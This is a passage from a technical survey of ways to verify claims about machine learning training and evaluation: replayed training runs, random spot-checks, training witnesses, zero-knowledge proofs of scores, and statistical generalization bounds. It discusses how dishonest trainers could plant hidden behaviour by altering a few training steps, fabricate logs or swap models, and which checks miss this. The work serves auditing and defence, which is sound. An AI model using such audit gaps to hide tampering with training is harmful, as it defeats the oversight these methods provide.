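Arun and colleagues combine this with a procedure for disputes. A client gives the same job to two or more companies and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds the first checkpoint at which their fingerprints differ. The companies rerun the stretch between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat the process until the dispute narrows to a single step. With 20 checkpoints in each round, they rerun less than 6% of the run. They then compare fingerprints for every operation within that step, and the referee calculates the first operation on which they differ. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the client can be the referee.

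The client only has to trust that at least one of the companies is honest, without knowing which. If all of them cheat, the client gets a wrong result, because matching answers raise no dispute and the referee still accepts a wrong answer when they differ. This arrangement also at least doubles the total cost, since at least two companies must each do the whole job.

The first version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers on a single GPU. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), also at Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on a cluster so that anyone can repeat any single step on one ordinary machine and get identical bits. Besides fixing the order of additions, they had to set a single convention for three other things that vary between setups. Only some chips treat numbers very close to zero as zero, different chips produce different random numbers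 from the same seed, and standard software changes the order of the training examples when the number of GPUs changes.

The developers released the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. No single auditor can afford to repeat the whole run, so the developers want many people to check different steps. A reader who has repeated one step has to trust other people's reports about the steps they repeated, and has to trust the developers about any step that nobody has repeated.

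Making training exactly replayable also slows it down less than it used to. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a case in which fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%, and lists DeepSeek-V4 as a large language model whose training software is already deterministic to the last bit. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method that gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, even when engineers divide the work among the GPUs differently. It is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, though it uses 4-bit numbers, which are quicker to process.

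*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tolerance but bases it on measurements of how far honest replays differ across ten GPUs. It compares gradients instead of weights, because later parts of a training step can shrink a suspicious difference. With fixed training settings, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest replays, and checking added 14.3% to the computation. The guarantee covers only deviations that push the gradients past the tolerance. It also assumes that a majority of the committee doing the replays is honest, that the measurements used to set the tolerance are honest, and that the trainer can't predict which segments will be replayed.

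### How many segments to check

A verifier without the compute to repeat every segment can repeat a random selection. The prover has to commit to the whole run before the selection is made, since a dishonest prover who knew the selection could compute only those segments.

Suppose a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, and a replay exposes any fabricated segment that the verifier picks. One random pick lands on a genuine segment with probability 1 − *s*. The prover gets away with it only if all *k* picks do, so the probability of detection is at least

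1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a prover fabricates 5% of the segments of a training run and a verifier checks 60 at random, the probability of finding at least one fabricated segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the prover fabricates only 0.1% of the segments, the probability falls to about 6%.

| Share fabricated | 10 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
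| 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |

The number of checks needed for 95% detection is roughly 3/*s*, however long the run is. For 0.1% that means about 3,000.

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection, because a sensible verifier never picks the same segment twice. For a run of *N* segments with *m* fabricated, the exact chance is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*)/C(*N*, *k*), where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* segments out of *N*. Xia and colleagues calculate this for a run of 200 steps with ten checked. The verifier has a 5% chance of finding a single altered step, a 22.8% chance of finding at least one of five, and a 40.9% chance of finding at least one of ten. The simpler formula gives 40.1% for the last case.

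How well random checks protect a client depends on the cheat's goal. If a company skips about half the run to halve its computing costs, ten checks will catch it 99.9% of the time. But someone planting a hidden behaviour in the model may need to alter only a few steps, and random checks will probably miss those unless the verifier repeats most of the run.

Instead of picking steps at random, an auditor can look for suspicious ones, as Jia and colleagues did by checking the largest moves. Xia and colleagues tested a mixture of the two methods. They ranked steps by how unusual the reported changes in loss and weights looked, checked more of the top-ranked ones, and drew the rest at random. They set the number of checks so that each method had at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step. Compared with purely random checks, the mixture cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered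 learning rates, but increased it by 38% when updates were skipped, because skipped updates didn't look unusual. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not have. Random checks don't need this knowledge, because their guarantee depends only on how many segments are bad.

### Replay in a scientific workflow

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for researchers who check each other's work. A scientist first tries out any settings they like, then posts a *blueprint* on a tamper-evident public ledger. The blueprint fixes the data, network, settings and procedure for one run. The scientist trains the model to that blueprint and commits to the checkpoints after every epoch. A second scientist trains a reference model under the same blueprint, statistically compares the gradients in the two runs, and replays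 ten random segments of the submitted run, each 50 steps long.

The experiments used three small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One separated particle collisions of interest from background, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues tampered with the gradients in some runs, corrupted training data in others and fabricated part of the record in a third group. They report that the verifier achieved F1 scores of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.98 on the three networks. The F1 score combines the share of bad runs that the verifier rejects with the share of rejected runs that are bad, and a perfect score is 1. The verifier rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

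Nearly all of this came from the replays. When a fabricated record copied the statistics of genuine training, no statistical detector did much better than chance at telling it from an honest one. The replay results roughly matched the formula, which predicts that at most 35% of runs will pass when 10% of each run is fabricated and ten segments are checked. Between 31% and 49% passed.

The tolerance still matters. In one of the runs that passed, the verifier had picked the segment in which the real training stopped, but 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine, so the error stayed below the limit.

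SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because of the reference run. Replaying the ten segments takes less than a second and a half. Nguyen and colleagues justify the extra computation on the grounds that retraining alone can't show whether a run was honest, since two honest runs from different starting weights produce different models. But a verifier who has all the checkpoints could replay every segment with about as much computation as one training run, without relying on a probabilistic check. At this model size the statistical test adds little, and for larger models the reference run would take a great deal of computation.

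SciCheck assumes that the second scientist follows the procedure and does not collude with the first, and that the first does not know which segments will be checked until the whole run is committed. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger, and a full version would also have to confirm that the segments form a continuous run ending in the submitted model.

### A witness on the trainer's own machine

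All these methods require someone to store checkpoints and send them to a verifier, which is a burden for models with billions of parameters. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) moved the replay to the trainer's computer, where a separate program runs alongside the training and writes a signed record of every update. Each record contains a fingerprint of the batch, a fingerprint of the optimizer's internal state and a *sketch* of the weights. To make the sketch, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed narrow matrix and fingerprints the much smaller matrix that results. Anyone who secretly changes the weights between two updates will alter the sketch unless they change a great many weights.

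After each update, the program draws a random number to decide whether to rerun the update and compare the results. It reran about 1% of updates. The draw depends on the records already written, so the trainer can't know whether an update will be rerun when choosing what to do. The verifier later checks the signatures and comparisons in the chain of records and confirms that the published model belongs to the chain. For a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory.

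Much of that efficiency comes from trusting the program that makes the records. This program runs on the trainer's machine, where the trainer controls the memory, storage and other software, whereas in mathematics the trusted checker runs on the sceptic's computer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and make it check itself for changes, and they assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. Their proofs use a stronger arrangement, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran correctly, but the fast version relies on the disguise. They also assume that standard fingerprints and signatures are secure, as nearly all such systems do.

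Repeating 1% of the updates, like any other spot-check, can easily miss rare departures from the declared procedure. If a trainer departs from it in 300 updates, the program has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them, but if the trainer does so in only one, the chance is 1%.

### What an accepted log leaves open

If the group that compared training methods A and B submits flawless logs for both models, readers know that the declared data, code and seeds produced these two checkpoints. But if the code contains a bug, the replay repeats it. As a control, Xia and colleagues tested harmful data that had been declared. Their audit should not flag this data, because every step follows the agreed procedure.

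Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. SciCheck can confirm that a run followed its blueprint, but it "does not verify how the scientist arrived at that blueprint". The ledger keeps every posted blueprint, including rejected ones, but no record of what the scientist tried before posting. This omission is deliberate, because researchers seldom know the right settings in advance. A certified run can therefore be the best of fifty, and its log would look the same if it were the only one. To show that there were no other runs, a log would have to cover every computer the group could have used.

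Logs are more useful for detecting leaked test questions. Liu and Sharma record a fingerprint for every stretch of training text of a certain length. A reader can calculate the fingerprint of a test question and look for it in the record, even if the developer keeps the data private. The same search can support a claim that a text was not in the data, which earlier statistical methods could not do reliably. This is progress because leakage is one of the most common reasons to doubt a benchmark score, and readers have usually had to rely on the developer's own search.

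The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss reworded or translated questions. It also covers only the data that the trainer declared, so only the occasional replays can catch undeclared data. In the experiments, the replays caught it almost every time once there was enough to poison a model, but Liu and Sharma had spread it evenly over the run. A benchmark of 1,000 short questions might instead fit into a single batch of a large training run, and the program would have only a 1% chance of replaying that update. Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard can also record the inputs and outputs of an evaluation, but it doesn't check how the trainer scored them.

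Readers cannot tell from any log whether the comparison was fair. If the group barely tuned method B, a verifier who repeated the run would still get the same checkpoint and the same 684 correct answers.

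## Cryptographic proofs of training and evaluation

To replay training, a verifier needs the trainer's data and weights and enough hardware to repeat at least part of the run. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the verifier check the trainer's claim, usually within seconds, without repeating the run or seeing the data or weights, but the trainer has to do a large amount of extra computation to produce it. Unlike a Lean proof, a zero-knowledge proof leaves a tiny chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, and most versions also assume that the prover can't break the underlying cryptography.

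### Turning a network into equations

The proofs use a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided by the usual rules. One example is the whole numbers from 0 to 100, where every result is the remainder after division by 101, so 60 + 50 = 9. Real systems often use a prime with about 77 digits in place of 101. Field arithmetic is exact, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result, as it can with floating-point arithmetic on a GPU.

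The prover multiplies all weights and inputs by a fixed scale and rounds them to whole numbers. The network then becomes a long list of equations, and the witness is every intermediate value the network calculates. Checking each equation directly would take the verifier as long as running the network and would reveal the weights. The prover therefore commits to the weights and intermediate values, and a series of random challenges reduces all the equations to a few claims about single numbers. The prover can prove these claims by *opening* a commitment, which means revealing one number calculated from the hidden data, with a short proof that it matches the commitment.

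### Sumcheck by hand

Most of the computation in a network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of the resulting matrix is a sum. The *sumcheck* protocol, introduced in 1992, lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up.

Suppose a unit multiplies the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 by the weights 2, 3, 4 and 5 and adds the results. The prover claims that the total is 49. Label the four positions with two bits, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula *x*(*a*, *b*) = 1 + 3*a* + *b* gives the input at each position, and *w*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + 2*a* + *b* gives the weight. (Any four numbers have a formula like this, usually with an extra *ab* term.) With *g*(*a*, *b*) = (1 + 3*a* + *b*)(2 + 2*a* + *b*), the claim becomes

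*g*(0,0) + *g*(0,1) + *g*(1,0) + *g*(1,1) = 49.

The formulas also have values at points that match no input, such as *a* = 5, and the verifier uses those points to test the prover. In the field of remainders modulo 101, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The prover adds the terms for *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, leaves *a* open, and sends the result, *g*₁(*a*) = 8 + 21*a* + 12*a*². The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 8 + 41 = 49.
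2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and calculates *g*₁(5) = 413, which leaves the remainder 9. The prover now has to show that *g*(5,0) + *g*(5,1) = 9.
3. The prover sends *g*₂(*b*) = 91 + 28*b* + *b*², which should equal *g*(5, *b*). The verifier checks that *g*₂(0) + *g*₂(1) = 91 + 120 = 211, which leaves 9.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates *g*₂(7) = 336, which leaves 33. The prover now has to show that *g*(5,7) = 33.
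5. The verifier calculates *x*(5,7) = 23 and *w*(5,7) = 19. Their product is 437, which leaves 33, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claims that the total is 50 must send a false formula in the first round, for example 8 + 22*a* + 12*a*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 50. At *a* = 5 this formula gives 14 instead of 9, so the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. Two different quadratic formulas agree at two points at most, so a random challenge lets the prover get away with a false claim with probability at most 2/101 in each round, or about 4% over both rounds. With a 77-digit prime, the chance is practically zero.

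For four terms this saves no work, but a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only *n* rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. The last step still needs the values of *x* and *w* at a random point, and these depend on every input and every weight. The prover supplies the weight value by opening a commitment. The input value is a claim about the previous layer's output, so another sumcheck checks it, and this repeats back to the network's input.

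Sumcheck adds little computation to a matrix product. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) describes a version in which the prover multiplies two *n*×*n* matrices with any ordinary method and then does extra work that grows only with *n*², while the standard multiplication method takes about *n*³ steps.

*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger, 2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that an honest prover always succeeds and that a false claim passes with a probability of at most *nd*/*p*, where *n* is the number of variables in the formula, *d* is its degree and *p* is the size of the field. The theorem doesn't cover the programs that people run or the other parts of a proof system. The paper lists several earlier mistakes in such systems, including one that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash, where the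 published setup data contained extra information that made the proofs insecure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem in a reworked version of the code for zkLLM, a system for proving the outputs of language models. The check still passed after a change to the model's weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

### Tables for everything else

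Networks also contain functions, such as ReLU and the exponential used in attention, that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For each of these functions, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all permitted input-output pairs. For a ReLU whose inputs are whole numbers from −2 to 2, the table is (−2,0), (−1,0), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). The prover must show that every input-output pair of the function in the computation appears in the table.

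To do this, the verifier draws two random numbers, *r* and β. The prover turns each pair into one number by adding *r* times the output to the input. Write *s*ᵢ for the numbers from the computation, *t*ⱼ for those from the table, and *m*ⱼ for how often the computation used table entry *j*. If every pair is in the table, then

Σ 1/(β + *s*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(β + *t*ⱼ).

If the prover includes an invalid pair such as (−1,1), the left side almost certainly has a term with no counterpart on the right, so the two sides agree for only a few values of β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them.

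Lookup tables have to stay small enough to handle, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input to the exponential function into five digits, looks up each digit in its own table of 65,536 entries and multiplies the results.

### Three statements a proof can establish

A proof can show that a particular output came from a particular model. A company that sells access to a large model could secretly answer with a smaller one, and a client who knows the commitment to the large model's weights can detect the switch. But Xia and colleagues point to an attack in which the provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters while choosing weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proofs are still valid, because the provider did run the committed weights.

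A proof can also show that the trainer carried out every update step on committed data, which would certify the run link. This takes far more computation because a run has many steps, and each includes gradients and weight changes. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), later systems such as Kaizen try to reduce this computation by combining the proofs of many steps more efficiently.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) observe in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that even when every training step is proven correct, a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model. They propose proving instead that the final model is close to the mathematically best one, which takes the same amount of work however long the training was. Their method requires a convex problem, meaning one where any solution that is best locally is also best overall. Logistic regression,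 a simple classification method, is convex, but training a neural network generally isn't.

Lastly, a proof can certify the score link by showing that *this checkpoint reaches this score on these inputs*. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) did this by bundling the proofs for individual test inputs, so that a developer could publish a checkable accuracy figure while keeping the weights private.

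### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues collected the computing requirements that developers report and ran several of the systems themselves. The table shows some of the reported proving times, each on one A100 GPU. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

| What the proof shows | System | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 13 billion | about 13 minutes |
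| One fine-tuning step | zkLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| A score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
| A score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Proving the fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, even though the step is small. Liao and colleagues used one training example per step and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. The proving time of two to four minutes excludes the commitments, which take another 156 to 554 seconds. The slowest model therefore needs about 13 minutes per example, so proving fine-tuning on 10,000 examples could take three months on one GPU, or less if the trainer reuses the commitments to the frozen weights.

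When Xia and colleagues ran the same system on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving took 38 seconds for a 64-token example and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. They report that this is 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as the ordinary step, respectively. The second ratio implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds, but an A100 could not process 2,048 tokens that quickly even at its peak speed, so the thousandfold figure is more plausible.

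Proofs take a lot of time and memory for several reasons, so using better hardware to speed up one part would not be enough. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate value, and for a fine-tuning step these values take up far more memory than the model. Xia and colleagues found that the operation taking the most time varied with the proof system and the length of the text. They cite one project that made the sumcheck part of the proof about eight times faster but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

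The time needed to prove a single output is still falling quickly. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on one H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a newer GPU but with a model more than twice the size.

### Committing before the test

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove only the finished model's score, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training steps. An auditor first fixes the objective, such as the average loss on the next token, and the range of values that counts as a pass. The auditor chooses the test passages and sends them only after the trainer has committed to the weights. The trainer runs the model on them, announces the result and proves it, working back from the output through every layer with sumchecks and table lookups. The auditor checks that each layer's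 claim matches the next, rebuilds the public tables and accepts if the result falls in the agreed range.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false score passing the check at about 1 in 10³⁸. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proof is 17 to 20 megabytes for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes two to three and a half minutes for these models and about half an hour at 13 billion parameters, but the trainer can reuse the commitment in later audits. Proving results on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, at 50 seconds each, would take about 14 hours for one of the smaller models, which is practical for a published result.

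These proving times for a complete audit are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers, filled some gaps by interpolation and added up the results for each model, rather than timing a real model from start to finish.

The order of the messages matters as much as the proof. If the group that compared training methods A and B had known the test problems in advance, it could have trained on them, or saved fifty checkpoints and submitted the one that scored best, and a proof of the score would still be valid. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer has already committed to a checkpoint when the problems arrive, so a proof for any other checkpoint would fail. Researchers normally have to promise that they didn't adjust a model to its test, whereas here cryptography enforces that part of the experimental design.

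The audit works only if the trainer can't predict the problems. If the auditor takes them from a public benchmark, the trainer may have used some of them before committing to the model. The auditor also needs new problems for the next checkpoint, because the trainer has seen the old ones. The protocol doesn't stop a trainer who fails one audit from trying again with another model and publishing only the success.

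### The copy and the original

Liang and colleagues round a model's weights to integers and prove the score of that rounded copy. Users would normally run the floating-point original, which might answer a few borderline questions differently. The difference is probably unimportant for average loss, since Liang and colleagues expect fine-tuning to change the loss by much more than rounding does. A developer could also remove the difference by releasing the integer version, and Xia and colleagues suggest designing models to run in such formats from the start.

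The gap is more serious for proofs of training, where small differences can grow with every step. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that a proof of training should cover the floating-point operations that the GPUs actually performed. They cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of a large training run by about 500,000. In their proposal, the trainer makes the run exactly repeatable and publishes fingerprints of intermediate values during the run. A device on the network independently records the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks random steps, and the trainer proves only those.

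Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. They haven't built the system, and they list 13 open problems. Because the auditor would check only a sample, it would easily miss a handful of altered steps, as random replays do.

### What the auditor has to decide

zkLLMPoT doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights, although its name stands for "proof of training". Someone who had copied the weights from another company could pass the same audit. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a guarantee of a model's safety, origin or fitness for a particular use.

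The certificate's scientific content depends on the passages, objective and passing range the auditor chooses. Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on specialist text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, while training of this kind raised the loss on the original type of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor could therefore certify that such a model had improved or got worse, depending on whether the chosen passages were biomedical or general.

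## What a held-out test certifies about generalization

A cryptographic proof can show that a model got 9,500 of 10,000 test examples right, but researchers usually want to claim that the model will do well on examples outside the test. To state this claim precisely, they have to name a source of examples, such as all the photographs that people upload to a service. The *expected error*, *p*, is the probability that the model gets a new example from that source wrong. The *observed error*, *q*, is the share of the test examples that it gets wrong, here 5%. No program can calculate *p*, because the test leaves out most of the source's examples. Statistics can only bound how far *p* is likely to exceed *q*.

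### From a test score to an expected error

Suppose a group finishes its model first and then draws *n* test examples independently from the source. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the test makes the model look better than it is by *t* or more. The derivation has three steps:

1. Pick any positive number *s*. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative rarely reaches many times its average. Applied to exp(*sn*(*p* − *q*)), this means that the chance of *p* − *q* ≥ *t* is at most exp(−*snt*) times the average of that quantity.
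2. The exponent is a sum with one term per example. Because the examples are independent, the average equals a product of *n* separate averages. Each example counts as either 0 or 1, and a standard lemma then limits each of these averages to exp(*s*²/8).
3. The limit is now exp(−*snt* + *ns*²/8), which is smallest when *s* = 4*t*. This gives

P(*p* − *q* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²).

If the group accepts a probability δ of being wrong, it can solve for *t* and state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

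*p* ≤ *q* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122, so we can say with 95% confidence that a model with 5% observed error has an expected error of at most about 6.2%. The 95% means that if many groups drew fresh test sets and calculated limits this way, at most 5% of the limits would be too low. The Chernoff bound is sharper because it takes into account that errors are rare, and it gives a limit of about 5.6%.

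The same method applies to the comparison between training methods A and B, whose models solved 712 and 684 of the same 1,000 problems. On each problem the difference between the two models is −1, 0 or 1, a range twice as wide as for a single model's score, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 7.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The lead is only 2.8 points, so method B's model could still be the better one. By this formula, the group would need about 7,600 problems to rule that out with the same lead, although a test that counts only the problems on which the models differ might need fewer. Even then, the result would apply only to these two checkpoints, not to the training methods, because the group ran each method with only one seed.

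A program can check this arithmetic but not the premise that the examples are independent. Suppose the 10,000 examples are ten rewordings each of 1,000 questions. The test then contains only 1,000 independent items, and the limit rises from 6.2% to 8.9%. A search might find the rewordings, but other problems can't be detected from the data. The test file can look the same whether the group drew the examples at random or discarded the ones that seemed too hard.

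### Picking the best of many models

Now suppose the group tried 1,000 models on the same test set and reports the best one. The probability that at least one of them looks better than it is by *t* or more is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. This is the *union bound*, and it changes the limit to

*p* ≤ *q* + √(ln(1000/δ) / 2*n*).

The limit rises to about 7.2%. Because the number of models appears inside a logarithm, even a million models would raise it only to 7.9%. A large test set can therefore remain informative after many uses, provided readers know how many models the group tried. If the group says it tried only one, readers will calculate 6.2%, and they can't detect the error from the test data or the winning model.

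The union bound also assumes that the group chose all 1,000 models before seeing any scores, whereas researchers normally look at one score and then decide what to try next. In a competition with 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are hidden, a team that knows nothing could submit 1,000 random lists of answers, each of which would score close to 50%. If the team then flipped the answers in every list that scored below 50% and submitted the majority vote of all 1,000 lists, this final list would score about 60% on the test but still only 50% on new questions. The union bound allowed for an error of 2.2 points, but the real error is about 10, because the last submission depends on the earlier scores. A valid count would have to include every list that the team could have submitted after any possible sequence of scores.

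Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less by showing a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the previous best. Nearly all the random lists would get the same reply, so the team would learn almost nothing from them. The rule also keeps the number of possible sequences of replies small enough for a union bound.

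The protection requires more test data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples has to grow roughly with the inverse cube of the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for a single fixed model. The required number also grows in proportion to how many accounts a participant holds, which the organiser may not know.

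The *reusable holdout*, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), lets researchers use the training data freely but access the held-out data only through an algorithm. In its best-known version, the algorithm compares a result on the two datasets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which reveals little about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size.

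### What happened to ImageNet

Both methods need somebody to keep the answers secret and control access to them. Many popular benchmarks publish their answers, so anyone can score any number of models, and nobody counts how many. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for years, so it was reasonable to suspect that much of the reported progress would not carry over to new images.

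For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, so chance can't explain a drop of 11 points.

However, the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and a model that beat another on the old images usually beat it by more on the new ones. If years of reusing the old test images had caused the drop in accuracy, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had chosen them after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they selected images whose labels more people agreed on, most of the drop disappeared.

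These results partly support common practice. Researchers broke the theory's rules, but the comparisons between models mostly held up. The absolute scores did not, even though the new images came from as similar a source as the people collecting them could manage. One possible reason for the stable rankings is that honest researchers try sensible ideas and don't submit random lists of answers to work out the correct ones, but no theorem guarantees that such behaviour keeps rankings stable.

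### Bounds that need no test set

The union bound can also cover models that researchers choose using the training data, so they don't have to set any data aside. Instead of sharing δ equally among 1,000 models, they share it unequally among all the models that anyone could store in a computer file. A model with a file of *L* bits gets the share 2⁻ᴸ. If the file format ensures that no file is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most 1. For all models at once, with confidence 1 − δ,

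*p* ≤ *q* + √((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*),

where *n* and *q* are now the number of training examples and the error on them. This is a *compression bound*. Picking one of 1,000 models takes 10 bits and again adds 2.2 points when *n* is 10,000. A model that takes 100 bits adds 6 points, and one that takes 1,000 bits adds 19. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits, and the limit is far above 100%. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it promises no more than anyone knew already.

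Compression bounds come close to the certificates used in mathematics. A program can unpack the compressed model, count its bits, measure the training error and evaluate the formula. But the bound holds only if the researchers fixed the file format before seeing the data and the examples are independent. Recent papers often call the bound a certificate. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), for example, defines a certificate as a mathematically established guarantee "under the stated assumptions", so a reader still has to check those assumptions.

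*PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to models that draw their weights at random from a distribution *Q* for each use. Researchers fix another distribution, *P*, before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between *Q* and *P*, which measures how much more specific *Q* is than *P*, replaces the term *L* ln 2, and the formula gains a small correction. If the network works well with a wide range of weights, *Q* can be broad, which makes the bound tighter.

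Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used PAC-Bayes to get the first meaningful bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They started from a trained network and searched for the broadest distribution of weights around it that kept the training error low. On a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they proved that randomised networks with weights drawn from such distributions had an expected error of at most 16% to 22%. Held-out data gave an upper bound of about 3% for the ordinary network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended compression bounds to ImageNet but described them as far from tight.

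### Bounds for language models

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss on a token can be arbitrarily large, so researchers mix a little random guessing into its predictions to limit the loss before computing a generalization bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. Because there are relatively few documents, the models had to be extremely compressible, and those with the best bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

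*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, using a theorem for sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can be useful even for models with much larger compressed files. The paper proves a loss of at most 4.28 bits per token for a compressed version of LLaMA2-7B, where random guessing gives 14.97. The bound for LLaMA2-70B, a better but much larger model, is 6.39 because its compressed file is longer.

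The bound from Lotfi and colleagues limits the average loss if a new next token were drawn for each context in the dataset. It doesn't cover new contexts, which are what users type. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bound the same kind of quantity in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They estimate that for a typical model, the bound is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss itself is around 2 nats, and random guessing gives about 11.

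*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest pretraining bounds by describing a model by how it learned instead of listing its weights. A student model generates possible training texts, a teacher model picks one, and the description records only the teacher's choices. The more closely the two models agree, the fewer bits each choice takes. For billion-parameter models, the bounds are tighter than those from storing each weight in 4 bits, even assuming 4-bit storage doesn't make the model worse. They also tighten as models grow, if the training data grows in proportion.

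The bounds apply to the student, which imitates the teacher. Producing the file can also take prohibitively long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the file's length from a run in which the student trains directly on the teacher's texts. A sceptic therefore has no file to unpack, and has to either trust the run that produced the length or repeat it.

Bounds are tighter for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, because the file has to describe only the change. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on tasks whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large update without restrictions, then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded its numbers to five levels. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed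 accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's. These bounds cover new problems, but only ones from the same source as the training problems.

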